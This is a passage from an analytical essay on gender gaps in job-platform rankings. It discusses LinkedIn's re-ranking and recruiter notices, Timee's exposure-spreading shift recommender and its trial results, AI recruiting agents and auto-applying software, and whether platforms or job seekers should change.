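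The demonstration probably used a favourable example, so it doesn't show what the tool usually does. If the second location had as many matching engineers as the first, half of them must have been women. Even if it had three times as many, women must have made up 40%. Few places have such a high share of women among their software engineers.

The notices could still change the pool of candidates, which re-ranking cannot do. LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithm would put five women on a first page of 25 if the pool were 20% women, and eight or nine if it were 35%. A suggestion to accept a different skill could also bring in women who had not listed the one the recruiter first asked for. Inactive women would still rank below active ones in the larger pool.

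It isn't clear whether the feature still exists. LinkedIn's researchers described it in 2023, but Behzad and colleagues never saw it during their audit. They searched for jobs where women are a minority, such as construction manager and software developer, so it should have appeared at least once if it was working, unless LinkedIn offers it only in the full version of Recruiter.

Since 2018, LinkedIn has also given employers reports on how their job adverts and messages perform by gender, according to Recruiter. This suggests the company already has the data to publish reply rates for women and men.

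### Spreading attention at Timee

A platform can also change which opportunities it shows people. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Timee, Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts, which had more than seven million registered workers in 2024. The first worker to apply for a shift on Timee gets it, without an interview or résumé check, so employers don't choose among candidates. Workers save jobs they like to a list of favourites and get a notification when the employer posts a new shift.

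Timee's old recommender showed each worker the 16 jobs they were most likely to save. This sent many workers to the same popular jobs, some of which rarely had shifts, while other jobs had too few workers. Popular shifts also fill quickly, so workers who open the app only occasionally often miss them.

The new recommender gives each job a score that determines how long it stays eligible for recommendation:

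1. Each place on a posted shift adds 50 points, and each place left unfilled adds a further 125.
2. Recommending the job to workers takes points away.
3. As the app fills a worker's 16 places, jobs with low scores drop out, and the app picks the one the worker is most likely to save from those that remain.

Sekiya and colleagues first tried this in a simulation with 1,000 workers and 838 jobs, based on Timee's 2024 data from Hokkaido. The share of workers looking for a shift who found one rose from 57.6% to 70.0%. A simpler method, limiting every job to the same number of recommendations, raised it to 64.2%.

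The field experiment did not measure that rate. From 12 January to 11 February 2026, Timee used the new recommender in Aomori prefecture and kept the old one in neighbouring Iwate. Compared with Iwate, Aomori gained about nine matches a day, with a margin of error from almost none to about 18. Timee keeps the usual number of matches confidential, so the percentage increase is unknown. The share of posted places that workers filled did not change, but it was already about 85% and had little room to rise.

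These two results are hard to reconcile. Employers in each prefecture posted just under 10,000 shifts over the 41 days of data, or roughly 240 a day. If each shift had one place and the number of shifts stayed the same, nine more matches a day would have raised the share filled by nearly four points. Employers in Aomori may have posted more shifts for unrelated reasons, or the extra matches may have replaced ones workers would have found in another way. With only one prefecture in each group, the experiment can't rule out local causes like these. Sekiya and colleagues expect larger gains over a longer period, because workers' lists of favourites change slowly, but that expectation also comes from simulation.

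Timee did not design the system for demographic fairness, and Sekiya and colleagues did not measure its effects on different types of worker. The system also spreads attention across jobs, whereas a recruiter's search spreads it across people. The nearest equivalent of an unfilled shift would be a candidate who wants work and has received few messages. LinkedIn used a similar idea when it gave inactive members a bonus in its connection suggestions, but a recruiter can still pass over anyone the platform moves up.

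### AI that recruits and AI that applies

LinkedIn's AI hiring agents search for candidates and help recruiters contact them. In April 2026 the company said its agent products were on track for $450 million in sales over the coming year, according to Allwork.Space's *LinkedIn's AI Recruiters Take Over 'Low-Value' HR Tasks* (2026). In January 2026 LinkedIn reported that candidates accept 66% more of the messages sent by recruiters who use its Hiring Assistant, according to a blog post by Pin, a recruiting-software vendor.

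Better matching could explain that increase, but so could choosing people who usually reply. Suppose half of the suitable candidates are active and accept 20% of messages, while the other half are inactive and accept 4%. A recruiter who writes to everyone would have a 12% acceptance rate. An agent that writes only to active people would have a 20% rate, which is 67% higher, even though its candidates are no better qualified. LinkedIn's newest agent does show recruiters how receptive each candidate seems to be, but how much this affects who gets contacted is not public. If agents do favour active people, the platform will collect even fewer replies from everyone else.

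Agents could also weaken the case for ranking by responsiveness, which depends on recruiters having little time. An agent can write to 60 people as easily as to 20 and send a reminder three weeks later. That would help Helen, the accountant who wants a new job but opens the site once a month. However, candidates would get more unwanted messages.

Applications may be becoming a worse sign of interest. Behzad and colleagues cite LinkedIn's figures that more than 10,000 members apply for jobs every minute and seven people are hired, which is over 1,400 applicants per hire. These odds give people good reason to let software apply for them. If software sends 200 applications for a half-interested man and a very keen woman writes five herself, a ranker that counts applications will score him as 40 times as interested. Where one group uses such tools more than another, the activity gap will grow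 even if both are equally keen to move.

Platforms could rely less on activity counts and more on asking people directly whether they want to move. That answer is harder to inflate than the number of applications, because people can give it only once.

### Who has to change?

If a platform encourages women to apply more, log in more often and list more skills, the extra work falls on the people its ranking disadvantages, while the platform could leave its ranker as it is. Helen has little time to spend on the site, and a training course would leave her with less.

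The extra work might not help either. In LinkedIn's 2019 research, women were already more likely than men to get the jobs they applied for, so additional applications could go to jobs that suit them less well and be rejected more often. Rank is also relative, so if a reminder makes both women and men 10% more active, their order in the list stays the same. Even when a measure helps the people it targets, they may take jobs that others would have got, a problem that Sekiya and colleagues point out in earlier research on job recommendations.

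This objection is much weaker against changes that require no effort from job seekers. Women in Gee's experiment applied more because a number appeared on the page, and a faster site or a notice to recruiters requires nothing from candidates. But platforms can't do everything themselves. For example, if a data analyst has never listed Python, only she can tell the platform that she knows it.

A platform could reasonably ask people once for information that only they have, such as their skills, whether they want a new job and how often they check their messages. It has much less reason to make them keep proving their interest by logging in. If Helen could say that she wants a new job and reads her messages monthly, recruiters who can wait for a reply would know to write to her.
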